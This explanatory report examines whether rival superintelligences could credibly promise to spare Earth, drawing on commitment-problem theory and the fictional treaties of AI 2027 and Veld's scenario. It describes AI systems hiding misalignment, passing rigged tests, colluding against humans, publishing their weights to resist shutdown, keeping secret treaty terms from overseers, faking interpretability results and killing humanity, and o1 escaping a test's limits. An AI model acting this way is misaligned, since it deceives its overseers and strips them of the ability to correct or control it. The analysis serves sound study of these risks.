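# Could rival AI systems credibly promise to leave Earth and human property alone?

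## What would be renounced, and what makes a promise credible

In some scenarios for advanced AI, two or more AI systems, each stronger than any human state, divide the Solar System and the stars between them and agree to leave Earth to humans. They might make that promise to one another, as rival empires did over small countries that neither wanted the other to have, or they might make it to us. Either promise would be a renunciation, which means giving up any present or future claim to a place or to someone's property. The question is whether anyone would have good reason to believe it.

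The systems in such scenarios are superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. As of December 2026, no such system holds territory, and no AI system can sign a treaty. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* applies only to treaties between states. Company law has moved a little further. Officials in Delaware have drafted a bill for an "artificial intelligence company", a firm that an AI agent would manage day to day, but Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced it in the legislature. Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for "non-human corporations" that could sign contracts and hold assets. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, pointed out that even the most autonomous format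 needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's initial obligations. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four US states that forbid AI personhood outright, and they think the situation is unstable.

The proposals all concern future systems. A few come from written scenarios that include treaties, and the nearest real models are the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties, in which governments showed restraint over places without residents. The subject is no longer only a matter for fiction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the problems people should prepare for now.

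### Earth, and what people own

An AI system could stay off all land and still kill everyone living there. Solar collectors near the Sun could intercept Earth's sunlight. Waste heat from enough industry could warm the air beyond what crops can tolerate, and a thick shell of machinery in low orbit could shade the ground and stop anything from leaving it. For people to go on living here, a promise to leave Earth alone would have to cover the surface (including the oceans and everything underground), the air, the climate, incoming sunlight, and the nearby orbits that satellites use. Sunlight is difficult to include because it crosses space that the systems would by then count as their own.

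Human holdings are a separate matter from Earth itself. They are what people own or control, on Earth or off it, such as land, firms, shares, satellites and money. Leaving a mountain alone is enough to preserve it, but a share has value only while a company, a registry and a court continue to honour it. A system that stayed away from Earth could therefore keep its promise about the planet and still leave a pension fund's stake in a lunar mining firm worthless. A system could also respect every property title and still harm Earth by blocking its sunlight.

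The two promises can also conflict. A Delaware-style company could own warehouses and data centres in its own name. An AI system with a few thousand such companies would have to sell them, or at least stop buying, before its promise to leave Earth alone meant much. A renunciation also covers only the promiser's own conduct, so it does not oblige one system to stop another from taking what the first has given up. A power that promises to defend an arrangement against anyone who breaks it is a guarantor, which is a much more demanding role.

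### Why a deal that suits everyone can fail

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) began his account of promises by noting that law textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, alongside the right to sue. Lenders will not deal with a firm that cannot be sued, so exposure to lawsuits gives the firm the power to make a promise. The Delaware plan rests on the same idea. Under the plan, set out in a Fortune (2026) commentary co-written by the state's Secretary of State, the AI-run company can sue and be sued in its own name. Its single member, a person or another firm, must keep it adequately capitalised, so a plaintiff who wins has something to collect.

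Without a court that can enforce promises, even people with the best intentions may be unable to make a deal they both want. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, and may mean it, but once free would have every reason to go to the police. Both want to make the promise binding but may find no way to do it. This is called a commitment problem, in which parties fail to reach or keep a deal because one of them cannot bind itself to honor the deal once it is in a stronger position.

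The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used commitment problems to explain why states fight even though war destroys things both sides could have shared. He starts with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may never get that peace, and dealing with each other repeatedly does not help, because whoever is cheated the first time is dead. States face a similar problem when striking first improves a side's chance of winning. If the improvement exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting (measured on the same scale as the prize), no peaceful division will hold. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common; he does not find leaders reasoning that way even in July 1914. It is still a concern for rival AI systems, because their pledge about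 Earth would last no longer than the peace between them.

In his second case, the important one here, side A is rising, side B is declining, and both know it. Suppose everything they dispute is worth 1 in each period, and each period counts for 0.9 of the one before, so owning everything for ever is worth 10. A would win a war today with probability 0.5, and a war in any later period with probability 0.9. Fighting would reduce B's payoff by 0.5.

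If B fights now, it can expect 4.5, which is half of 10 less the cost of the war. If B waits, A will demand the most that B would concede rather than fight, leaving B 0.05 per period. Even if A gives B everything in the first period, which is the most it can offer, B gets 1 plus a remainder worth 0.45 today. That total of 1.45 is less than 4.5, so B attacks. Yet a permanent half share would have been worth 5 to each, better than war for both. In Fearon's notation, B attacks whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances before and after the shift, and c is B's cost of war.

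In this model, each side understands the other's motives. B fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an invasion, so reassurance about A's intentions is useless to it. B needs a way to hold A to the half share once A no longer needs B's consent. Fearon thinks Russia was in A's position before 1914, and that a Russian promise to go easy in the Balkans after its army had grown would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states that watch a rival approach superintelligence.

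Territory can make the problem worse when it is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use the new position to press for more. Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism underlies this kind of case, the rising power and the first strike. A settlement that gives AI systems everything except Earth resembles the Finnish problem on a vast scale, because it gives the energy and matter of the Solar System to the side whose strength was already the problem. Fearon describes two ways to reduce the danger. A rising state can give away some of the sources of its new power to avoid provoking an attack, and territory becomes less dangerous if the sides can transfer it in slices small enough to keep adjusting the balance as they go.

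### The condition for keeping a promise

Where no court exists, Schelling wrote, agreements hold because cheating would destroy future opportunities that are worth more than the momentary gain. Add the chance of outside punishment and the condition fits on one line:

K + pL ≥ G

Keeping the promise is worth K to the promiser. Taking what it promised to leave alone has an expected value of G − pL, where G is the gain from taking, p is the chance of punishment, and L is the loss if punished. K, G and L must be in the same units and measure value to the promiser, however unusual its preferences.

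Suppose a system gains nothing from keeping its word (K = 0) and values Earth at 100. If it breaks its promise, it has a 0.2 chance of being punished (p) and would lose 1,000 if it were (L). The expected loss of 200 exceeds the gain of 100, so the promise holds. If the system later grows so strong that the worst anyone can do to it is 50, the expected loss falls to 10 and the promise fails. Better surveillance would not help, because even certain punishment would bring an expected loss of only 50. At p = 0.2, the promise fails once L drops below 500, so it can fail while the system is still vulnerable.

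*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a historical example of L falling. European powers made treaties with Native American peoples and broke a number of them when the tribes could no longer resist. The essay is mainly about a young AI that people could still shut down, which offers them a good share of the universe if they let it grow. The AI is in the same position as the kidnapper's prisoner, and the researchers advise people to refuse. Once the system is a superintelligence, people cannot punish it, so pL is zero. The researchers expect K to be close to zero as well. They regard human honour as an accident of evolution, an instinct that took less effort than calculating the effects of each act on one's reputation. They doubt that training would produce the same instinct in a machine,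 or that the instinct would survive the machine's growth if it did.

That last part is a forecast about minds nobody has built, and a reader may reasonably think honour is more likely. K can also come from other sources, such as trade or a reputation with third parties. In an aligned AI, one that pursues the aims its developers intended, K might be so large that the system would spare Earth even if it faced no punishment, so a promise would add very little. The promise matters only if the system is misaligned or people are unsure of its aims.

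But the essay has a stronger point, which holds even if one is optimistic about honour. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to expect will be kept even when breaking it would be advantageous, so others must be able to tell that the inequality is true. The essay compares this to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it does not. The buyer should pay only if the chance that it runs is at least 80 per cent, and a salesman's sincerity does not help a buyer who cannot tell him from a crook. An AI's promise is even harder to check, because the system that makes it may not be the one that has to keep it. The K that matters is that of the successor system, the later AI that an earlier one becomes, trains or designs. That successor may not feel bound by the earlier promise, just as most adults, the essay notes, do not feel bound by what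 they promised at the age of four.

They make one large exception for two superintelligences, which might be able to examine each other closely enough to make binding deals. The two would also be strong enough to hurt each other, and if both kept growing, L would not have to shrink. Rivalry matters here because two systems that promise each other to leave us alone might each be able to punish the other for breaking its word, while no one could punish a single dominant system for breaking that promise to us.

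### Party and beneficiary

If two AI systems promise only each other not to take Earth, they can also cancel that promise without people's consent. The systems are the parties to this self-denying pledge, and people are its beneficiaries, who gain from it without having made it. Schelling defined a promise as a commitment to the second party in the bargain, and that party can release the promiser. If both systems come to prefer taking half of Earth each, they can release each other and start, whatever people want. This is called a mutual waiver. It reduces p in the inequality to zero, because the only power that could have punished the taking has agreed to it.

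States have faced this difficulty too. Under Article 34 of the United Nations convention on treaties, a treaty creates neither rights nor obligations for a third state without that state's consent, and Article 36 lets the parties grant a third state a right if they intend to. People might likewise ask the AI systems to grant them a right in the pledge, or ask to sign it themselves. Signing would let them refuse a waiver, but it would not give them any way to punish systems that went ahead without their consent.

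Any proposed promise of this sort, in history or in fiction, has four questions to answer.

1. What does keeping it cost? The main part of the answer is G, the gain forgone. Schelling noted that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy the island's usefulness. Nobody can do that to a planet with people on it, so G falls only if the systems can get what they want more cheaply somewhere else.

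2. Who can check it? Verification is the means by which one side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. Schelling's advice was to write the bargain in terms of something observable and, where performance is a matter of degree, to fix a limit even if the limit is arbitrary. "Do not dim the Sun" needs a percentage. Otherwise a system can take the light in slivers, none of them large enough to start a war over.

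3. Who enforces it? Somebody has to supply p and L, and has to be both strong enough and willing at the moment when taking has become attractive. Willingness is the harder half. Once a threat has failed to deter, as Schelling observed, the one who made it has nothing left to gain by carrying it out, and a guarantor of Earth would be in that position the day after Earth was gone.

4. Who is a party? If people signed, the systems need their consent to change the terms. If people only benefit, the systems need nothing from them.

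## Three fictional treaties in which AI systems divide space

The most detailed proposals for leaving Earth to humans come from fiction written to explore strategy. The best known is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, race to superintelligence. The story has two endings, and AI systems negotiate a treaty in each. A third treaty appears in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on the same story that Steven Veld wrote during a training programme for alignment researchers.

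The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2027* a forecast, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played war games) and comments from more than 100 people to write it. The group wrote the unhappy "race" ending first, following whatever seemed most plausible. It then returned to the branching point and wrote the "slowdown" ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown treaty is therefore a guess about how things would go if they went well, and poor evidence that they will. Instead of either ending, the group recommends a "verified slowdown" agreed between governments, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. In its later scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, a deal of that kind delays superintelligence until 2040.

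### DeepCent-2 sells China

OpenBrain's best model in 2027, Agent-4, is misaligned. In the slowdown ending, the committee that oversees the company votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down, and start a new line of models whose reasoning they can read. By April 2028 that line has produced Safer-4, an aligned superintelligence. DeepCent could not risk such a delay. It picked an alignment method that seemed fine to everyone in the room, and its model DeepCent-2 is misaligned and hides this.

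Human diplomats try to settle the matter at a summit in June 2028. The Americans say they could prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if they had its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Chinese suspect a trick. The Americans then offer a set of tests that China can run in its own datacentres. Older Chinese models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those datacentres, and the talks make no progress.

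In July DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge, perhaps through euphemisms in its public writing that it could deny later. It admits that it cares nothing for China and wants to keep gathering power, computing hardware and certain kinds of information forever, and to colonise the stars for resources. Safer-4 answers that its own training succeeded and that it will one day help Americans and their allies settle the universe. Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little what happens on Earth and leaves it to Safer-4. In return for a few per cent more of the resources in space, it also agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state. In 2030 protests spread across China, the government's own AI systems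 sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup follows.

DeepCent-2 gives up Earth easily because it expects to find what it wants elsewhere (how much it would be giving up is disputed, and depends largely on sunlight). The same indifference makes China easy to trade away, and DeepCent-2 can get something in return for a billion people because Safer-4 cares who governs them. DeepCent-2 promises Safer-4 that it will give up Earth, but no one promises anything to the people who live there.

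### Two misaligned systems settle with each other

In the race ending, the committee continues. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims, and Agent-5 wins the American government's trust. By early 2028 only DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same given the chance. The two systems have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each then warns its own military about the other country's terrifying new weapons and gets factories and robots as a result.

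In 2029 the two systems propose the treaty that ends this arms race. A new AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. It inherits the misaligned aims of both systems, although the public is told that it will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The treaty divides space by having one AI pursue what each system wanted, rather than by drawing a border.

For a while people prosper as diseases disappear, everyone receives a generous income, and the Dow Jones passes one million. Consensus-1 waits to move against them because every month of growth improves its chance of success. By early 2030 its robot economy has filled the special industrial zones and large parts of the ocean, and it easily gets permission to build where people live. It works around them for about three months. Then it finds them too much of an impediment, infects most of the world with biological weapons and sends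 drones after the survivors. Until the last few months, anyone judging Consensus-1 by its respect for human property would have been reassured.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and his colleagues explain that if Earth had been special to Agent-4, the system could have preserved it and taken material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. People die because they are in the way and sparing Earth would be slightly less convenient. Neither of the systems that negotiated the treaty had any reason to ask for an exception.

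In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms doubts that the AI would use bioweapons. He expects that a single fused superintelligence would move on to tools more efficient than humans, and either breed the remaining people into something like pets or kill them with ordinary robots. He finds the treaty plausible, though. He thinks superintelligences in this position could probably design a joint successor that splits the resources fairly.

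### Three-quarters of space under threat

Kokotajlo admits that the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 just lets the humans shut it down. Harms had made a similar objection, since he expected Agent-4 to have escaped its datacentres as a precaution. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 fights back. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies itself with DeepCent's model, which soon becomes Deep-2. When the United States orders its shutdown, Agent-4 publishes its own weights and offers its services to governments. More than a dozen start to use it, including Russia, India and Brazil. The United States relies on Elara-3, a mostly aligned model from a rival company.

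By late November 2027 Agent-4 and Deep-2 have access to drones and missiles in many countries and are helping terrorist groups to make viruses, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. Like the declining side in Fearon's model, they have reason to fight now, because the United States has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon outgrow them. They try to provoke a world war. On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, but the American response is limited, and the two systems decide to bargain instead.

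Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell Elara-3 that they can do enormous damage and will if they have to. They say they care little for Earth and Elara-3 may do what it likes there, but in return they want most of everything else. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 will get 25 per cent, and Elara-3 will manage the other 25 per cent on behalf of the United States and its allies.

That is a strange result, since Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war. Veld explains that Elara-3 hates the destruction a war would bring and is as averse to risk as the humans it represents. Some invented odds show how much the explanation depends on risk aversion. Suppose war would give Elara-3 a 60 per cent chance of all of space and otherwise nothing. If twice as much space is worth twice as much to it, war is worth 0.6 and the deal 0.25, so it would prefer to sign only if war did damage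 worth more than a third of the universe. If value rises only with the cube root of its share, a certain quarter is worth 0.63, and Elara-3 signs even if war does no damage. If losing would leave Agent-4 and Deep-2 with nothing, and they value their 10 per cent chance of winning at a tenth of space, any joint share above that is an improvement. The deal gives them 75 per cent, of which Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

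The forum writer StanislavKrym thinks the shares need more explanation (*StanislavKrym's Shortform*). He argues that if humanity and Deep-2 could each destroy the other, they should get half each. To get more, Deep-2 and Agent-4 would have to commit in advance to destroying the world if they didn't get it. Such a commitment is hard to believe, given Schelling's point about failed threats. Veld partly answers this by having his two systems expect the United States to make them irrelevant anyway, so they have less to lose by fighting than a human government would.

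A commenter on the AI Futures Project's page raised a more practical problem, which is that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to prove they have weapons they have spent the past few weeks hiding. In the story, Elara-3 already suspects they have the weapons, so their message is enough. A less suspicious opponent would want to see the weapons, and might then destroy them.

### How Consensus-1 binds the systems that built it

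Agent-4 and Deep-2 needed no treaty with each other. Copies of both ran throughout DeepCent's operations, and neither could seize power alone, so both kept benefiting from cooperation. Veld points out that the same arrangement cannot work between the pair and Elara-3, because the balance of power is shifting too quickly. Elara-3 might become superintelligent and easily dispose of the other two, or Agent-4 and Deep-2 might build a decisive weapon first. So he borrows the following solution from *AI 2027*.

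1. The systems write a public treaty that their governments will like. In the slowdown ending this "decoy" is a peace agreement that gives America and China nearly everything they want. In Veld's scenario it is an arms control treaty for AI. Either way it gives governments a reason to allow inspectors in and replace their hardware.

2. They design Consensus-1 together. In the slowdown ending its overriding purpose is to enforce their real agreement, and no later order or attempt at retraining can change that.

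3. They design chips that can run only Consensus-1. The chips show signs of tampering if anyone interferes with them.

4. Each side replaces its old chips in stages, under inspection and at about the same pace, so that neither gets an advantage by backing out. The most important chips can go first.

5. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of the chips on both sides, it has the power to enforce the agreement. It can also look for any datacentres that either side has hidden, so nobody has to find every last chip beforehand.

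In this report's terms, the parties build their own guarantor, Consensus-1. Veld compares it to a government that people submit to because it stops their neighbours from stealing. It also solves the problem in Fearon's model. Elara-3 cannot credibly promise to stay content with a quarter of space after it has become much stronger, but with Consensus-1 running on most of the world's chips, Elara-3 never becomes the strongest system.

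### The months before the chips arrive

In *AI 2027* the replacement takes several months, and ordinary life continues meanwhile. In Veld's much gloomier account, the three systems need nearly a year to make enough chips, and until then they need restrictions that inspectors can check by looking. About 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power is shut down on 1 January 2028. In the clusters that stay on, workers cut the high-speed cables between chips so that nobody can train a new model, and inspectors from several countries stay on site. Intelligence agencies search for secret datacentres and hope to keep them below 5 per cent of the total. The United States watches laboratories everywhere for signs of bioweapons. AI companies ration their services and withdraw their most expensive models, the economy is in disarray, and some people want to abandon the treaty. The AI systems all advise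 their governments to keep to it. By spring, inspectors have devices that can tell whether a server is training an AI, and the first treaty chips come into use. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

All this halts the race. While nobody can train a stronger model, Elara-3 cannot pull away from Agent-4 and Deep-2, so they have no need to attack before that happens. The enforcer would come too late without that pause.

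The pause depends on how much the parties can hide. An appendix to *AI 2027* compares ways to verify it. Spies are the easiest to fool. Switching chips off is the simplest measure to verify but the most expensive. Tamper-resistant devices could report what each chip is doing, but each side would have to help design and install the other's. Lie detectors might one day work on officials, though officials would not welcome them. A hidden cluster with 5 per cent of a country's former computing power would do research at about 5 per cent of the former speed, or about 18 days' progress in a year. That may be tolerable for one year, but over a longer period the side that was better at smuggling would gain the advantage. Harms expects a good deal of cheating, with American and Chinese researchers carrying on in secret while their governments appear to cooperate. He thinks that if both governments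 really did stop, enthusiasts would take the models to other countries and start again there. He believes only a worldwide halt is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to get.

One side might also break the agreement openly. *AI 2027* gives the example of a side that backs out when the replacement is 30 per cent complete. That side has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that now runs Consensus-1, along with everything its rival has. If strength is measured in chips alone and each side starts with 100, the side that backs out has 70 against 130, which should deter it.

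The example works because the sides are equal. Earlier in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. If the stronger side starts with 500 chips and the weaker side with 100, and the stronger one backs out after replacing 30 per cent of its chips, it has 350 chips against 250 and might well win. The two sides are level only at 40 per cent. A side with s times its rival's chips stays ahead until it has replaced a fraction (s − 1)/(2s) of them, which approaches a half as s grows. Chips are a crude measure of military strength, and a side that is ahead might still not want war. But the weaker side has to trust the stronger one during the first part of the process, and the device was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. Sending the new chips to the stronger side first would shorten that period.

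Veld writes that his fictional treaty could break down at any time, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would go back to trying to take over and a world war would follow. He finds it hard to say whether the treaty is more likely to hold or collapse, and he followed the outcome in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo, commenting on the draft, finds the crisis and the grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

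### Building an enforcer that enforces the right thing

If Consensus-1 is built wrong, its makers have no remedy. It runs on most of the world's chips, so nobody can punish it, and its only reason to keep the bargain is whatever motive they managed to build into it. *AI 2027* treats building in that motive as the easier half of the problem. Its appendix on treaties concedes that nobody can do this today, but argues that once people know how to make a superintelligence follow a list of principles, they can make one follow a treaty.

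That is a lot to assume. DeepCent-2 and Agent-4 exist because their developers tried something similar and failed. Veld's three systems are more capable than those developers, but even they are "not entirely confident" that they have built the agreement into Consensus-1's goals, and they have to wait to see if they get their share of space. Veld has doubts about the device as well. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it upheld a treaty in the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He cannot tell whether he returned to the solution in *AI 2027* because it has merit or because he lacked imagination.

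Gatlen, in a response to *AI 2027*, doubts that the two systems in the race ending would manage to build a joint successor. Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2, so DeepCent-2 would struggle to know whether Agent-5 had hidden something in the successor. To allow for that risk, it might demand such good terms that Agent-5 would prefer to fight. Gatlen also thinks the work would take too long, because an AI's values are spread through its whole structure. He gives an intuitive estimate of 90 per cent that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its values and transplant them accurately. In that time humans might notice, or somebody might build a stronger system.

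The point about time is weaker against the other two treaties. In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1 has to enforce an agreement about who gets what, which should be easier to specify than everything two alien minds care about. The point about checking applies to all three, and *AI 2027* gives a reason to take it seriously. Before the treaty, Agent-5 builds a tool that is supposed to show humans what an AI is thinking. The tool passes all their tests, then falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. A system that can deceive its overseers this way might also deceive a weaker rival. The risk is smaller in Veld's scenario, where the negotiators are closer in ability. Researchers have also studied agreements in which programs read each other's code before they act, and those might not need a third system.

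Gatlen suggests a lottery instead. Suppose that in a fight there is a 50 per cent chance that both systems are destroyed, a 40 per cent chance that Agent-5 wins, and a 10 per cent chance that DeepCent-2 wins. They could agree to draw lots and delete the loser, giving Agent-5 an 80 per cent chance of survival and DeepCent-2 a 20 per cent chance, double what each would have in a fight. Gatlen admits that this agreement still has to be enforced. Somebody must make sure that the loser is deleted, and there is no stronger third party to do it. The lottery would also be worse for people than a division of space, because it leaves one misaligned system with no rival.

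### Who knows the real terms

All three treaties have a public version and a private one, and most of humanity sees only the public one.

| Scenario | What the public hears | Who knows the real terms |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | America and China have made peace | Safer-4, DeepCent-2 and the White House |
| Race ending of *AI 2027* | Consensus-1 wants both countries to flourish | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2; no human |
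| Veld's 2026 scenario | The major powers have agreed to control AI weapons and research | Elara-3, Agent-4, Deep-2 and the highest levels of the American government |

The White House learns of the secret terms because its AI is honest and reports the whole negotiation, as Safer-4 and Elara-3 both do. The systems on the other side tell their governments only about the public treaty. *AI 2027* considers whether an American official could warn China by swearing to the truth while connected to an excellent lie detector. China would not trust a detector that an American AI had built, and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged any that China built for itself. The Americans have little reason to warn China in either story, since the secret terms favour them at China's expense.

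A reader of Veld's scenario wondered why other countries would sign the treaty, since they would want to know why the United States was giving up its lead and who would enforce the terms. Veld answers that their leaders believe the treaty covers much less than it does, that the AI systems can fool them easily, and that their main alternative is war. That may explain why they sign, but it also means they cannot hold anyone to the terms. The actual agreement includes the removal of the Chinese government, for example, and that government cannot object to a breach because it does not know the agreement exists.

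Another reader thought the Americans were fooling themselves too. He argued that as Consensus-1 takes on running the planet, the officials who oversee it will be unable to check its decisions and will only ratify them. Veld calls Consensus-1 an impartial arbiter between the AI systems, but he gives people no way to dismiss it.

### Whose Earth it is

In the race ending, as in the other two stories, two systems that do not trust each other avoid a war by building a joint successor, and they get what they bargained for. Everyone dies because neither system wanted people to live. In the other two stories, Safer-4 and Elara-3 want Earth for humans and obtain it from rivals who hardly value it. Consensus-1 can then protect Earth from those rivals (DeepCent-2 in one story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 in the other), but not from Safer-4 or Elara-3, which may do as they like with the planet. People's safety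 therefore depends on the aims of Safer-4 or Elara-3, as it would have without a treaty.

If Consensus-1 puts the treaty's original terms above any later order, as it does in the slowdown ending, its makers cannot agree to release each other from the treaty and divide Earth. People would benefit from that even though they never signed, but they would also be unable to correct a bad bargain. In Veld's ending, humans settle other galaxies, but three-quarters of space is permanently closed to them on terms that a few officials accepted in December 2027.

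Leaving Earth "to humans" also means leaving it to particular humans. Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, and countries join an American-led world government. In the slowdown ending, a committee of technology executives and government officials, including the President, controls Safer-4. Kokotajlo and his colleagues find it plausible either that the committee would eventually hand that power to Congress and the public or that it would keep it.

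## What it would cost to spare Earth: the dispute over sunlight

Some optimists expect real AI systems to treat Earth as DeepCent-2 does, because space is so large that they would give up almost nothing by leaving one planet alone. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that space suits well-designed robots and offers them far more than Earth's thin biosphere, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. In *The Limits to AIs*, Bardi thinks that people and AI systems are competing for land now, but that this will end as the systems find much better energy sources in space. They may then leave most of Earth to us, with a boundary something like a treeline between them and us.

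This is a claim about G in the condition for keeping a promise, K + pL ≥ G. It says the gain from taking Earth is so small that almost anything would outweigh it. That is probably true for an AI that already has the Solar System, but it doesn't settle whether anything would outweigh even that small gain, or what happens before the AI has the Solar System.

### Seventy-seven dollars

In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputed the optimistic claim that a superintelligence would spare Earth a little sunlight. He kept hearing it from "effective accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* reprints his reply. He imagines a superintelligence with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that catches all of a star's light. Leaving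 a hole in it for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77, which was the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily send you the money, but he won't because he has no reason to.

Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth explains very little about where his gifts go, not that he never gives. If Arnault handed out $77 at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things to spend $77 on. In the inequality, when K and pL are both zero, any G above zero is enough to break the promise. An AI that did care about people would not need a large Solar System to help them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 gigawatts in total, or about four millionths of the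 sunlight that falls on Earth.

People might instead try to buy the sunlight, which Yudkowsky compares to trying to get $77 out of Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Arnault might want the biscuit, and might even get more than $77 worth of pleasure from it, but he won't pay $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere. The law of comparative advantage does show that a country can gain by trading with a neighbour that is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes thirty hot dogs and thirty buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps thirty buns for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, the hours fall to 25 and 45.

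But the law only shows that trading is better than not trading. It assumes that Sylvania continues to exist, and doesn't address whether Freedonia would gain even more by taking Sylvania's land. Europeans in the Americas often found that they gained more by taking land than by trading. Earth could earn its sunlight through trade only if it used the light to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could produce with the same light.

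The argument also holds only if the AI wants all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that went off to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that an easygoing AI might build a successor that was not easygoing, and that an AI with a hundred different goals would want all the sunlight if more energy could always serve just one of them a little better. As evidence, he cites a security exercise that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The software that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a way into the system running the test and started a new copy of the software with a command that printed the answer. The exercise shows that o1 persisted at a set task, but it is weaker evidence that a later system would want even the half-billionth of the Sun's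 light that reaches Earth.

### How the design of the gap changes the price

Earth intercepts the light that would otherwise pass through a disc of its own radius, R. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d, the Sun's whole output passes through a sphere of radius d. The fraction is one area divided by the other:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R at 6,371 km and d at 149.6 million km, R/2d is 2.13 × 10⁻⁵, and its square is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

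That figure assumes the gap follows Earth exactly. A permanent hole in the swarm would drift out of line with Earth, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does (once every 88 days at Mercury's distance). Each collector would instead have to turn edge-on as it crossed the line between the Sun and Earth, then turn back. A cruder rule would have each collector turn edge-on whenever it crossed the plane of Earth's orbit, wherever Earth was, which would leave a ring open all the way round. Seen from the Sun, the ring is as wide as Earth, or 2R/d in radians, so it takes up R/d of the sphere. That is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 94,000 times as much as the moving gap. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be $7 million. The ring wastes more sunlight, but errors matter less, since a collector that fails to turn will usually shade an empty stretch of Earth's orbit.

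Both figures are calculated as if the Sun were a point, but it is 109 times as wide as Earth. For people on Earth to see the whole Sun, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 km across, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and an open ring of that width would let out 0.7 per cent of the Sun's light. More collectors further out could catch nearly all the light that missed Earth, if someone built them. Sparing Earth's daylight could therefore mean giving up anywhere from half a billionth of the Sun's output to 0.7 per cent of it, depending on the design of the collectors, which a promise to "leave Earth alone" does not specify.

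### What a month is worth

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares puts more weight on time. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI can take both the Sun and the biosphere, and the biosphere is worth burning if it yields more energy than it takes to collect. From memory, he estimates that burning a square metre of it gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, a finished Dyson sphere would need less than half a millisecond to collect as much energy as the whole biosphere contains. The fuel therefore matters only at the start, when it might speed up the AI's thinking or its first probes. Soares argues that a faster start would let the AI reach extra galaxies before the expansion of space carries them out of reach.

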